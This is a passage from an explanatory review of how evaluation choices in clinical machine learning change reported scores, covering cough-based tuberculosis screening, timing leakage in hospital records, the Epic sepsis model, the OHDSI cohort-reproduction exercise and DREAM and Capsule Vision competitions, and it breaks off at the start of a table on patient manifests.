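Subedar and colleagues would filter out impossible values even where doing so slightly lowers performance, because no model should base a decision on a heart rate that can't exist. They want researchers to explain why each filter suits the clinical problem, as well as share the code. A reader could then tell a filter that removes faulty readings from one that removes difficult patients.

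Cohen and colleagues want doctors and machine learning researchers to agree on a single gold-standard definition that software can extract from hospital records. Van de Water and colleagues think no single definition can suit everyone, and that researchers should be able to change a task as long as they do so in a form that others can share. Cohen and colleagues are right that scores from different definitions can't be ranked together, however good the reasons for each definition. But a single standard would leave some hospitals with a label that they can't calculate, or one that doesn't fit the question they need to answer.

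A team can report its result under both the definition it prefers and a common one. The extra work can be small. Cohen and colleagues had to train only six more models, three each for H1 and H2, to find out how much of their label effect came from the patients they had excluded.

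## Different ways of scoring the same model

A team can get a different score without changing its patients, labels or type of model. For example, in the glucose study, two formulas gave errors of 15.45 and 22.06 mg/dL for the same model. Scores can also depend on how a team splits several recordings of one person, what it treats as known at the index time, and which of the model's predictions it counts.

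### Coughs from the same person

A lasting cough is a common symptom of tuberculosis, and several teams have trained models to detect the disease from a recorded cough, so that a clinic could use a smartphone to decide whom to send for laboratory tests. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (Kafentzis and Selisios, 2026) lists 15 such studies from 2018 to 2024, which used between 456 and 502,252 coughs. It gives no single metric for all 15. It lists sensitivity, the share of cases with the disease that the model flags, for 13 studies and AUROC for four. The sensitivities range from 0.70 to 1.00. Nine of the studies tested their models on a single split of the data, and the other six used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set.

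Most people in these datasets coughed several times, so a team has to decide whether to split the data by recording or by person. Kafentzis and Selisios found that most of the studies don't clearly state which they did. At least one study, Frost and Niesler (2022), split by person, training on 49 patients and testing on 25 others.

If a team splits the recordings at random, coughs from one person end up in both the training and test sets. The sound of a cough depends partly on the person's airway and habits, and on the phone and room. All of a person's coughs have the same label, because the laboratory result applies to the person. A model can therefore do well by matching each test cough to a similar-sounding person in the training data and repeating that person's label, without learning anything about tuberculosis. Such matching would not help in a clinic, where the patients are new.

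This kind of leakage would affect almost every test cough. The largest public dataset, CODA TB, includes a set of 9,772 coughs from 1,105 people in seven countries. Each person coughed at least three times, and about nine times on average. If a team puts a random 80% of the coughs in the training set, then for a test cough from someone with nine coughs, the chance that none of the other eight is in the training set is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000. For someone with only three coughs, it is 4%.

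Rajasekar, Balaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of tuberculosis using cough audio analysis*, trained a capsule network, a type of neural network, on these 9,772 coughs. On a single 80–20 split, they reported a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.96. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that the model leaves unflagged. According to Kafentzis and Selisios, the paper does not mention whether the split was by person.

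Two tests on this dataset did use different people for training and testing. Kafentzis and Selisios divided the 1,105 people into ten groups and tested simple models on each group in turn. *Accelerating Cough-Based Algorithms for Pulmonary Tuberculosis Screening* (Jaganath, Sieberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the other test, an open competition called the CODA TB DREAM Challenge. Teams trained models on data from the same 1,105 people, and the organisers tested the submitted models on 790 others whose data the teams had not seen.

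| Test | Split by person | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasekar and colleagues, coughs only | not stated | not listed | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Kafentzis and Selisios, coughs only | yes | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Best challenge entry, coughs only | yes | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Kafentzis and Selisios, coughs and clinical data | yes | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Best challenge entry, coughs and clinical data | yes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

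Of the 1,105 people, 295 had tuberculosis. At the rates Rajasekar and colleagues reported, a clinic would find 289 of them and send 32 people without the disease for tests. At the rates of the best challenge entry that used only coughs, it would find 236 and send 360 people without the disease for tests.

The coughs also added little to the better scores in the last two rows. Jaganath and colleagues built a model that used only clinical details, such as age, weight and fever, and had an AUROC of 0.817. The best entry that also used coughs scored 0.832.

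Leakage is the most likely explanation for the near-perfect result, but nobody has shown it directly. Rajasekar and colleagues used a more elaborate model than Kafentzis and Selisios did, which could account for some of the gap. However, many challenge teams also used neural networks, and none had an AUROC above 0.74 on coughs alone. The clearest test would be to score one model under both kinds of split, which Kafentzis and Selisios do not report doing. They did find a second study, by Yadav and colleagues (2024), that also did not mention separating people. It reported an AUROC of 0.91 on a larger version of the dataset, with about 450 coughs per person.

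Testing a model on people who were not in its training data does not guarantee that its score will hold elsewhere. *External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) tested the eleven cough-only challenge models on 303 adults with a cough in Lima, Peru. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.689 to 0.743 in the challenge but from 0.480 to 0.615 in Lima. The challenge had tested new people from the same seven countries as the training data, which did not include Peru.

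### When a result becomes available

Information can also leak from the future, and the times in a hospital record don't always prevent it. A blood test has an event time, when a nurse draws the sample, and an availability time, when the result enters the record. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores the two separately when it converts hospital records for machine learning. In one example from MIMIC-IV, a nurse drew blood for a thyroid test 40.1 hours after admission, and the result entered the record at 48.1 hours. A model making a prediction at 44.1 hours should not have the result, although the sample already existed. In another example, the result of a lung-fluid test appeared about two months after the sample was collected.

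For a prediction at time τ, their rule admits an event only if

event time ≤ τ and availability time ≤ τ.

To measure how much this matters, they predicted death in hospital or within a day of discharge for 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients, 3.2% of whom had the outcome. The model was a logistic regression that used counts of the codes in each patient's record. They kept the patients, labels and split fixed and varied what the model could use:

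- **Availability rule:** both times must have passed.
- **Event-time rule:** only the event time must have passed.
- **Backdating rule:** the model receives every diagnosis from the stay as if doctors had known it at admission.

Diagnoses are easy to backdate by mistake, because the MIMIC-IV diagnosis table gives no time for each diagnosis and a conversion script may attach the admission time. A prediction made at hour 6 could then use a diagnosis of cardiac arrest from day 9.

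The table gives the AUROC for the two extreme rules and for a model trained under one and tested under the other.

| Hours after admission | Availability rule in training and testing | Backdating in training and testing | Backdating in training, availability rule in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| 12 | 0.839 | 0.969 | 0.660 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 |
| 48 | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 |

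At hour 6, a team that backdated its diagnoses would report an AUROC of 0.965, but its model would score 0.642 in a hospital, where those diagnoses don't exist yet. Across the four prediction times, testing on backdated records inflated this model's AUROC by 0.269 to 0.323.

Backdating also produced a worse model. When Yang and colleagues tested both models using only information available at the time of prediction, the one trained on backdated diagnoses scored 0.169 to 0.188 lower than the one trained under the availability rule. It had probably learned to rely on codes that are missing when a real prediction is made. A reader who picked the model with the higher published score (0.965 rather than 0.829) would therefore get the one that does worse in use.

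The lag between a sample and its result mattered much less. When both were tested under the availability rule, a model trained under the event-time rule scored within 0.012 of one trained under the availability rule. But the inputs were counts of codes, so an early thyroid test showed only that someone had ordered it, not the result. A model that uses laboratory values could gain more from seeing results early.

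Yang and colleagues also used some information from the future when they chose the cohort, because they kept only admissions of at least 72 hours. A hospital cannot tell at hour 6 which patients will stay that long. This applies equally to all the rules, so the comparison between them is still fair, but even the 0.829 was measured on this selected group.

Many hospitals couldn't apply the availability rule fully. Yang and colleagues had to assume that information was available at the event time for 11.3% of timed events in MIMIC-IV, 51.0% in records from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in records from the University of Colorado. Researchers can report that they used only data from before the index time without being able to show when staff could have seen it.

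### Predictions made after doctors suspect sepsis

Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, also supplies a model that warns of sepsis. Version 1, from 2018, is a logistic regression that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Version 2, from 2022, uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Both versions score each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Version 2 is the commercial model that Dutta and colleagues tested under three definitions of sepsis.

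*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives Epic's own AUROC for version 2 of its sepsis model as 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites, while Dutta and colleagues give it as 0.84 to 0.88. Outside tests of version 1 had found much worse performance. Dutta and colleagues report that Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold in that study, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

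One criticism of version 1 is that it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards partly reflects that suspicion.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much a model's AUROC depended on predictions made after doctors had recognised sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 (4.9%) of the hospital stays they studied. Counting all predictions up to the point when a patient met the sepsis criteria gave an AUROC of 0.62. Excluding those made after doctors had recognised the condition lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, signs of treatment came before the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases, so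 the exclusion affected most sepsis patients.

Some reports of the study almost certainly misdescribe an AUROC of 0.53 as a share of patients with sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) states that the model gave higher risk scores to only 53% of the patients who got sepsis when predictions stopped at the first blood culture order. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* pairs the 53% with a figure of 62%, which matches the 0.62 in the paper. If the 53% is an AUROC, it is the share of pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, in which the patient with sepsis got the higher score.

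Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits to patients. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the data. An alert could also help a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis, for example by speeding up treatment, even if the model's AUROC was near chance before the doctor's first order.

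### One score per stay or every score

Version 2 performs better than version 1 when researchers exclude later predictions. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 in the same systems. Version 2 scored 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which is a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

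These AUROCs use one score per stay, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this method with evaluating every prediction. They studied 31,951 stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at three Boston-area hospitals. The hospitals had not yet switched on the alerts, so the model could not have influenced the doctors.

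To score each stay once, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest prediction in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest at any time if the patient never developed sepsis. To score each stay hour by hour, they took the highest prediction from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis at hour 40, and the model gives high scores at hours 5 and 35 and low scores otherwise. Under per-stay scoring, this is a success because the score at hour 35 falls in the eight-hour window and the one at hour 5 doesn't count. Under per-prediction scoring, the high score at hour 5 is a false alarm, and the low scores at hours 38 and 39 are misses.

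The first method also favours the model because stays without sepsis were short. They lasted a median of 4.7 hours, which allows only about 19 predictions and therefore few chances of a false alarm. Stays with sepsis lasted a median of 6.8 days.

The table shows version 2's AUROC for Sepsis-3 in the three studies.

| Predictions counted | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
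|---|---|---|---|
| One score per stay, before sepsis | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| One score per stay, before a lactate order | 0.81–0.90 | 0.75 | not tested |
| Every prediction | 0.75–0.86 (sepsis within 4 hours) | 0.84 (within 8 hours) | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |
| Every prediction, with repeat alerts muted | not tested | not tested | 0.53 |

In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 14.5% of flagged cases were right when scored per stay, but 4% were right when scored per prediction. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one fires. When the team simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been right.

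Scoring every prediction lowered the AUROC far less in the other two studies. In both, the hospitals had tuned the model to their own records, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. The way each team calculated the AUROC probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues computed an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. If the other teams pooled all hours, their figures also include easier comparisons, such as a newly arrived patient with sepsis against someone recovering on day five.

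The studies also disagree about lactate. Dutta and colleagues conclude that version 2 did not get significantly worse when they counted only predictions from before doctors recognised sepsis. But for Sepsis-3, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. Cutting off predictions at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, because their version of Sepsis-3 starts sepsis at the culture or the antibiotics and their main analysis had already dropped almost everything after that point.

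The lactate result is also hard to interpret, because the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 while the AUROC fell. A rise of that size suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients left in the analysis, so the filter may have changed the sample as well as the predictions.

Another rule removes patients before scoring begins. Epic recommends ignoring version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases, so the AUROC of 0.82 there covers only the remaining 70%. Elsewhere, it removed 9.8% to 20.0%.

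An alert also has to come early enough to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the median correct alert came two hours before onset. Many such alerts would therefore count as early predictions even though a doctor would already have begun treatment.

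### A correction or a different question

Whether a new score corrects an old one depends on what the first team claimed and what data the model would have when used. If a team claims that its model can screen people it wasn't trained on for tuberculosis, a split by recording doesn't test that claim, and a score from a split by person is a correction. A glucose sensor, however, collects weeks of readings from its wearer. Testing on people whose earlier readings were in the training data suits a device that adapts to each person, though it provides little evidence of how well the device would work on a new wearer's first day.

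Backdated diagnoses are not valid inputs for any prediction made during a stay. They would be valid for a task such as searching finished records for uncoded deaths, because its index time comes after discharge. Calling both tasks "mortality prediction" would hide this difference.

With Epic's model, the two methods partly answer different questions. A score per stay shows whether the model ever flagged a patient before sepsis, which is useful to a hospital that keeps a watchlist. A score per prediction is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. Tuttle and colleagues accept that each has its uses, but argue that the AUROC per stay is biased because the team chooses which predictions to count using an onset time that nobody knew in advance. Their lower figure is therefore partly a correction, although it also depends on their own choices, such as the eight-hour window.

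Excluding predictions made after doctors act corrects the score if the vendor promises early warning. But a doctor may order a lactate test for another reason and still miss the sepsis, and the stricter analysis would then discard a later alert that would have been useful. The 0.47 for version 1 therefore probably understates how often the model could help, while the 0.62 includes alerts that gave doctors no new information.

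Outside readers can rarely try these alternatives, because papers usually publish only the final score. Rescoring a model requires every individual prediction, with its time and the patient's label. Competition organisers have this information for every team, so they can rescore all the entries under a new rule.

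## Several teams given the same task

In a competition, the organisers choose the patients, labels and metric, and each team supplies only a model. Other cross-team exercises leave some of those choices to the teams, which shows how much the choices vary among qualified people. The most informative one comes from research on drug effects. The teams had to build a cohort from a published description, which is also the first step in reproducing a clinical prediction study, but they did not train a model.

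### Nine teams and one study

Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) is an international network of researchers who convert medical records into a common format, so that a query written for one database also runs on the others. At its 2021 symposium, 54 members formed nine teams and spent a day rebuilding the cohort of a published study. *Reproducible variability* (Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues, 2023) describes the results.

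The published study, led by Yasser Albogami, covered people with both type 2 diabetes and a chronic lung disease such as asthma. It found that patients who started a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a type of diabetes drug, were admitted to hospital for lung disease about half as often as patients who started a different type. The organisers chose this study because its description was unusually complete, with a flow chart of the exclusions, a diagram of the time windows and lists of diagnosis codes. OHDSI (2021) announced it as an example of current best practice. Wang and colleagues checked the reporting of 250 studies and found that 54% showed how many patients remained as the researchers applied their selection rules, and only 8% had a diagram of the design.

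Ostropolets and colleagues first built a reference cohort together with Albogami, using the same database of American insurance claims as the original study. They started with the 570,664 people who had begun taking one of the drugs and applied ten rules, which left 6,196.

The nine teams worked only from the paper and its supplement, without Albogami's help. Each had at least one specialist in the data format and one epidemiologist or clinician. They used ATLAS, OHDSI's tool for defining cohorts, which the organisers had already loaded with the reference cohort's lists of diagnosis and drug codes. The teams' definitions could therefore differ only in logic, such as how they combined the rules and which dates they counted. The organisers then ran all nine definitions on the same database.

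### Ten rules and 52 deviations

The teams produced nine different definitions. On average, teams matched the reference on four of the ten rules, and none matched it on more than six. The table lists each rule, the share of the 570,664 people who met it, and the number of teams that departed from the reference on it.

| Rule in the reference | People who met it | Teams that departed from it |
|---|---|---|
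| At least a year of earlier records | 55.3% | 0 |
| Older than 17 | 99.9% | 0 |
| None of a list of other conditions, such as lung cancer, in the past year | 85.7% | 1 |
| No insulin in the past year | 70.5% | 4 |
| No GLP-1 drug in the past year | 98.7% | 5 to 9 |
| Type 2 diabetes in the past year | 75.4% | 5 to 9 |
| Chronic lung disease in the past year | 7.8% | 5 to 9 |
| Not pregnant | 99.2% | 5 to 9 |
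| No DPP-4 inhibitor (a rival diabetes drug) in the past year | 83.2% | 5 to 9 |
| Already taking another diabetes drug | 56.2% | 5 to 9 |

The organisers' slides, *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* by Ostropolets, list how often teams deviated from the reference on each rule. For the six rules at the bottom of the table, all nine teams deviated on two, eight teams on another two, seven on one and five on one. Even so, every team was confident that it had translated the paper's logic correctly. A team that rebuilds a cohort for a machine learning study may be just as confident, and it will usually have no reference to check its work against.

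Deviations didn't always matter. Almost everyone in the database met the pregnancy rule, so a team could define pregnancy quite differently and still keep nearly the same patients. The lung disease rule mattered much more because it removed 92% of the people by itself.

### One sentence, four readings

The lung disease rule came from a sentence that also covered diabetes. Patients needed at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with both diseases in the year before they started the drug, and either diagnoses or dispensed medication could serve as evidence. Ostropolets and colleagues list four ways in which the teams turned this into logic:

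- **Reading A:** for each disease, the patient needs one inpatient visit or two outpatient visits with a diagnosis, or simply a drug for that disease.
- **Reading B:** a drug counts only if it is part of an inpatient or outpatient visit.
- **Reading C:** the same as B, but visits on the day the patient starts the GLP-1 drug also count.
- **Reading D:** both diseases must appear at the same visit, or at the same two outpatient visits.

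The reference differs from all four. For lung disease, it accepts a diagnosis at one inpatient visit or two outpatient visits, or a diagnosis together with a drug. For diabetes, it needs only one diagnosis. It also counts the day the patient starts the drug. These three invented patients show the effect. Each was diagnosed with diabetes at two earlier clinic visits, neither of which concerned their lungs.

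| Evidence of lung disease | Reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma diagnosis at two earlier clinic visits, no inhaler | in | in | in | in | out |
| Asthma diagnosis at one earlier visit and again on the day the drug starts, no inhaler | in | out | out | in | out |
| One inhaler collected from a pharmacy, no lung diagnosis | out | in | out | out | out |

None of these readings seems careless. The reference isn't obviously the best interpretation either, because nothing in the sentence suggests that one diagnosis is enough for diabetes but not for lung disease. Albogami knew what the original team had done, and some of that knowledge was not written down. Some of the differences counted as deviations were therefore due to missing information that no reader could have recovered.

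The paper by Ostropolets and colleagues also has similar slips. Its summary of the cohort reverses the rule, requiring one outpatient or two inpatient encounters. The text dates the first use of the drug to 2007–2017, while a table gives 2005–2017.

### Cohorts with few patients in common

The teams' cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 people, compared with 6,196 in the reference. The team with the largest cohort must have used a much looser definition of lung disease or a different starting event, because only 44,668 people met the reference's lung disease rule before the other nine rules removed anyone.

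Ostropolets and colleagues also measured how many patients each cohort shared with the reference, using the Jaccard index:

agreement = people in both cohorts ÷ people in either cohort

An agreement of 100% means identical cohorts, and the index falls quickly when cohort sizes differ. Even if the largest cohort had contained every patient in the reference, its agreement would have been 6,196 ÷ 63,619, or 9.7%.

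The published median agreement is 9.4%, with an interquartile range of 15.3% to 16.2%, which can't be right because a median has to lie inside that range. Ostropolets gives the nine values in the slides as 0, 0.8, 9.4, 12.8, 15.3, 15.3, 16.1, 17.2 and 35.4%, so the median is 15.3% and 9.4% is the lower quartile. The paper seems to have swapped the two. The correction doesn't change the conclusion much. If two cohorts are the same size, 15.3% agreement means they share about 27% of their patients, and the best team's 35.4% means they share about 52%.

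The nine teams didn't agree with each other either, with a median agreement of 10.0% between pairs of teams. If Albogami's unwritten knowledge alone had caused the low agreement with the reference, the teams should have resembled one another.

Most of the cohorts were similar in age and sex. Only two teams had a clearly different share of women (57% and 58%, against 66% in the reference). Ostropolets and colleagues divided the difference in each characteristic by its standard deviation and treated anything above 0.1 as a real difference. Every team's cohort differed from the reference on at least two characteristics, and most on at least five. The largest differences were in medical history, namely asthma, chronic lung disease and earlier use of metformin, a common diabetes drug. Prediction models typically use such variables as inputs, so two teams' cohorts could match on age and sex and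 still provide quite different training data.

Even with Albogami's help, the patients in the reference differed in some characteristics from those in the original paper, partly because the database's supplier may give different extracts to different institutions.

### How far the result carries over

The exercise covered one study over eight hours. Ostropolets and colleagues accept that the time limit may have affected the results and that another study might have given different ones. The teams also had an easier task than most outsiders who try to rebuild a study, because they had the code lists, which outsiders often have to guess, and a paper with better documentation than most. OHDSI had planned for the teams to define the outcomes too, but the published results cover only the patients taking the GLP-1 drug, so it is still unknown how much nine teams would disagree about a label.

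Applying the drug study's result to machine learning is an inference. A team that reproduces a prediction study also has to turn written inclusion rules into a query, and that step doesn't depend on whether a model or a drug comparison follows. But the size of the disagreement may not carry over. Insurance claims record visits and prescriptions, so a disease has to be pieced together from both, while many intensive care studies use simpler rules such as "adults with a stay of at least 48 hours". The cohorts that Johnson and colleagues rebuilt from MIMIC were at most 3.4 times the published size, compared with ten times in the drug study. Studies that define sepsis from cultures, antibiotics and organ failure scores are probably closer to the drug study in difficulty.

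Nobody estimated the drug's effect in the nine cohorts either, so it is unknown whether the differences between them changed the result. The estimate might have changed little, as in the drug studies that Wang and colleagues rebuilt. An AUROC could be more sensitive, but nobody has calculated one for nine readings of the same paper.

Ostropolets and colleagues conclude that journals should require code, because code preserves the original choices unambiguously. This may well be true, but none of their teams received the code, and their exercise used the tools that OHDSI promotes. *The reliability of replications* (2025) provides better evidence from social science. In that study, 85 teams tried to reproduce the numbers in a study of attitudes to immigration. The organisers randomly gave each team either the original code or only a description of the methods. Teams with the code matched 76.9%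 of results to the second decimal place, compared with 48.1% for teams without it. Even with the code, almost a quarter of the results didn't match, partly because the teams made mistakes.

### A competition to predict death

The DREAM challenges, which include the cough competition, are open contests in biomedicine. *Evaluation of crowdsourced mortality prediction models* (2024) describes one that ran from September 2019 to February 2020. Its 345 participants formed 25 teams and predicted whether patients would die within 180 days of their last visit to the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics. The teams tested their code on synthetic data and sent it to the organisers, who trained and scored every model on real patient records that the teams never saw.

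In the final round, the organisers trained the models on 942,381 patients and tested them on 168,708 who had visited in 2019, of whom 1.32% died. The 15 entries that completed this round had AUROCs from 0.771 to 0.947. Twelve used boosted decision trees, yet their AUROCs must have spanned at least 0.139, probably because the teams prepared the inputs differently. The winning team grouped codes into broad categories of disease and drug, and gave recent patients more weight in training. The runner-up chose its inputs by randomly sampling the available codes. It had a higher AUROC than the third-placed team (0.938 against 0.910) but a lower AUPRC (0.300 against 0.383).

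The organisers' choice of split also had a large effect. They scored the models on an earlier "leaderboard" set during the competition, then on the 2019 patients. Afterwards they pooled all the data, divided it again by time and retrained the models. The table shows five teams' AUROCs.

| Team | Leaderboard | Final test | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW-biostat | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| IvanBrugere | 0.968 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
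| ProActa | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.904 |
| AI4Life | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.971 |
| moore | 0.955 | 0.771 | 0.947 |

AI4Life had the best model of the 15 on two of the three splits, but UW-biostat won the competition because the organisers ranked teams on the final test. That test left six months between the training data and the test patients, and the hospital's records changed during that time. Among patients with any diagnosis on record, 19.5% had the code for a malignant prostate tumour in 2018 and only 1.5% in 2019, which must reflect a change in recording. First-time visitors also rose from 13.8% to 19.7% of patients, and AI4Life's model did worse on them. The official ranking is defensible because a test on later patients is closer to how a hospital would use a model, but it only shows how well the models performed across one particular gap.

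Because every team had the same test patients, the organisers could also compare subgroups. All the models were more accurate for women than for men, and they were consistently more accurate for Asian patients than for any other racial group, although Asian patients made up only 8.4% of the test data. The five best models had higher AUROCs for White patients than for Black patients, while four of the next five had higher AUROCs for Black patients. A gap that appears in every model probably comes from the patients or the records, such as differences in cause of death, which the organisers couldn't check. A single team with a single model couldn't have distinguished such a gap from one that changes direction between models and so depends on what each team did.

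All the models shared a problem that comparing them could not reveal. The index time was each patient's last visit, which leaks information from the future in the same way as the last blood sample in Yan and colleagues' COVID-19 model. The AUROCs may therefore be higher than the models would achieve at ordinary visits, but no team could vary the index time, so the spread between teams does not show how much higher. Some of the strongest inputs were do-not-resuscitate orders and palliative care codes, and the organisers noted that many models were finding the most obvious patients.

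A later DREAM challenge on COVID-19, with 482 participants, had a similar outcome. *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge* (2021) reports that accuracy was high overall and that limitations and bias appeared only in subgroups and on newly collected data.

### Agreement between the models

Teams with a fixed task can also disagree about individual patients. In the MARIO challenge, teams sorted eye examinations into classes such as stable, reduced and worsened. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) measures agreement between pairs of teams with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On data from Brest, the mean kappa was 0.494 for one task and 0.096 for another. On Algerian data, it was 0.292 and 0.043.

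On the harder task, the average F1 was 0.863 for stable eyes and 0.018 for worsened ones, so the models almost certainly classified most eyes as stable. Two models that both do this agree on most patients, but their kappa is near zero because their few other predictions fall on different patients. The paper's conclusion that the teams predicted essentially independently, with no signal in common, is therefore right about the worsened eyes, which are the cases that matter, but could mislead a reader about the rest. For a clinic that wants to catch worsening eyes, this is still a serious failure.

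### Rescoring Capsule Vision 2024

When every team has the same task, their scores should at least be easy to check. In *ReuScope*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to check the scores from Capsule Vision 2024, a competition to classify images from a camera that patients swallow. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, such as bleeding, ulcer or normal. The organisers released 37,607 training images and 16,132 validation images with labels, and ranked the teams on 4,385 separate test images whose labels they withheld. They later published the teams' predictions for the validation images, so anyone could rescore them.

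Choi and colleagues could not match two of the 27 prediction files to the images, because one listed bare filenames, some of them repeated, and the other listed paths from a Windows computer. All but one of the other 25 files reproduced the reported scores almost exactly. The exception came from a team the audit calls Team G. Its reported balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that the model identifies correctly, was 0.899, but the file scored 0.100, the same as a model that put every image in one class. Choi and colleagues did not establish the cause. The team or the organisers may have published the wrong file, and the discrepancy is not evidence that anyone cheated.

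An exact match for 24 files is a much better result than any of the rebuilt cohorts or re-implemented models achieved, and it required only a table of predictions and a scoring formula. But a reproducible score can still be a poor guide to how well a model works. One collection, Kvasir-Capsule, supplied 71.8% of the validation images. The organisers had split the images at random without grouping them by video, so all 41 of its videos had images in both the training and validation sets. For a typical validation image, the nearest training image was the next frame. The competition also had 216 groups of identical files that appeared in both sets. In 177 of these, the labels differed between the sets, so a model that had memorised the training image would get the validation image wrong.

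When Choi and colleagues rescored the 24 teams' files without the Kvasir-Capsule images, the average score (the mean of AUROC and balanced accuracy) fell by 0.050 and 19 teams changed rank. Giving each image source equal weight lowered the average by only 0.020. One team had a perfect score on every version of the validation set. A model trained on the validation images would produce this result, and the rules allowed teams to train their final models on those images.

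The 0.050 is not necessarily the effect of leakage, as an experiment by Choi and colleagues shows. They trained their own model with and without Kvasir-Capsule images. Removing these images lowered its balanced accuracy on the full validation set from 82.5% to 61.2%, but raised it by 1.4 points on the validation images from other sources. Leakage from overlapping frames can't be assumed to explain the whole 21-point drop, because the removal also took away most of what the model could learn about that collection's appearance. The model was left with only 66 training images of ulcers, all from another hospital, and it recognised 10% of the ulcers in the validation set instead of 98%.

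Rescoring the teams without the Kvasir-Capsule images didn't make their validation ranks better predictors of the final result either. The correlation between a team's rank on the validation images and its rank on the hidden test fell from 0.557 to 0.459. The hidden test was also much harder. Models that Choi and colleagues trained for it had balanced accuracies of 0.27 to 0.28, so a high validation score was a poor guide to performance on new patients.

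### What the two designs leave out

The drug exercise can show that teams can build many different cohorts from one description, but not how those differences affect a score, because nobody scored anything. In the mortality and capsule competitions, the teams' scores are comparable, but the organisers made the choices that might make them misleading. Every team shares those choices, so a ranking can look orderly even when the index time or the split is at fault. Detecting such a fault requires someone to vary the organisers' choices afterwards, as Choi and colleagues did, which is possible only if the organisers release the predictions.

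A combined exercise would give several teams the same database and clinical question, such as who will develop sepsis. Each team would choose its own cohort, index time and label, train a model, and score it on every team's dataset. With nine teams, this would produce 81 scores. Comparing one model's scores across the nine datasets would show the effect of those choices, and comparing nine models on one dataset would show the effect of the modelling. Nobody seems to have run such an exercise in clinical prediction. It would take a lot of staff time, since the earlier nine-team exercise took 54 people a full day for a single cohort.

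AI agents could make studies that give many analysts the same task much cheaper. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave one dataset and one hypothesis to many AI analysts with different underlying language models and instructions. The agents chose different variables, regression methods and ways of pooling data over time, as human teams do. The study wasn't clinical, and agents built on similar models may share blind spots that human teams don't.

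*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) comes closer to medicine, because some of its data come from SEER, an American cancer registry. Its agents reconstructed published findings and then tried alternative analyses. An alternative analysis affected 55 findings, and in 41 of them only one agent had spotted the problem. This suggests that a single re-analysis, by a person or a machine, will miss most of the choices that matter.

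Most of the alternatives had little effect, however, and an alternative that changes a result isn't necessarily a good one. A co-author with medical expertise examined five of the changes that one of the agents had produced and a language model had rated highly consequential. Two suggested an important change to the paper's conclusions, but the expert judged those alternatives less defensible than the original choices. The other three only qualified the conclusions slightly. An agent can quickly generate many versions of a sepsis cohort, but a clinician would still have to judge which ones a reasonable team might have chosen.

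## Sharing the exact list of patients, labels and splits

The nine OHDSI teams built nine different cohorts because each had to turn the same written description into a query. If a team publishes its exact list of patients, labels and splits, a second team with access to the same database can skip that step and look up the listed patients. Publishing the list takes little work, because a team already has such a table when it trains its model.

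### What a manifest holds

A full manifest would have these fields:

| Field | Example | What a second team learns |
|---|---|---|
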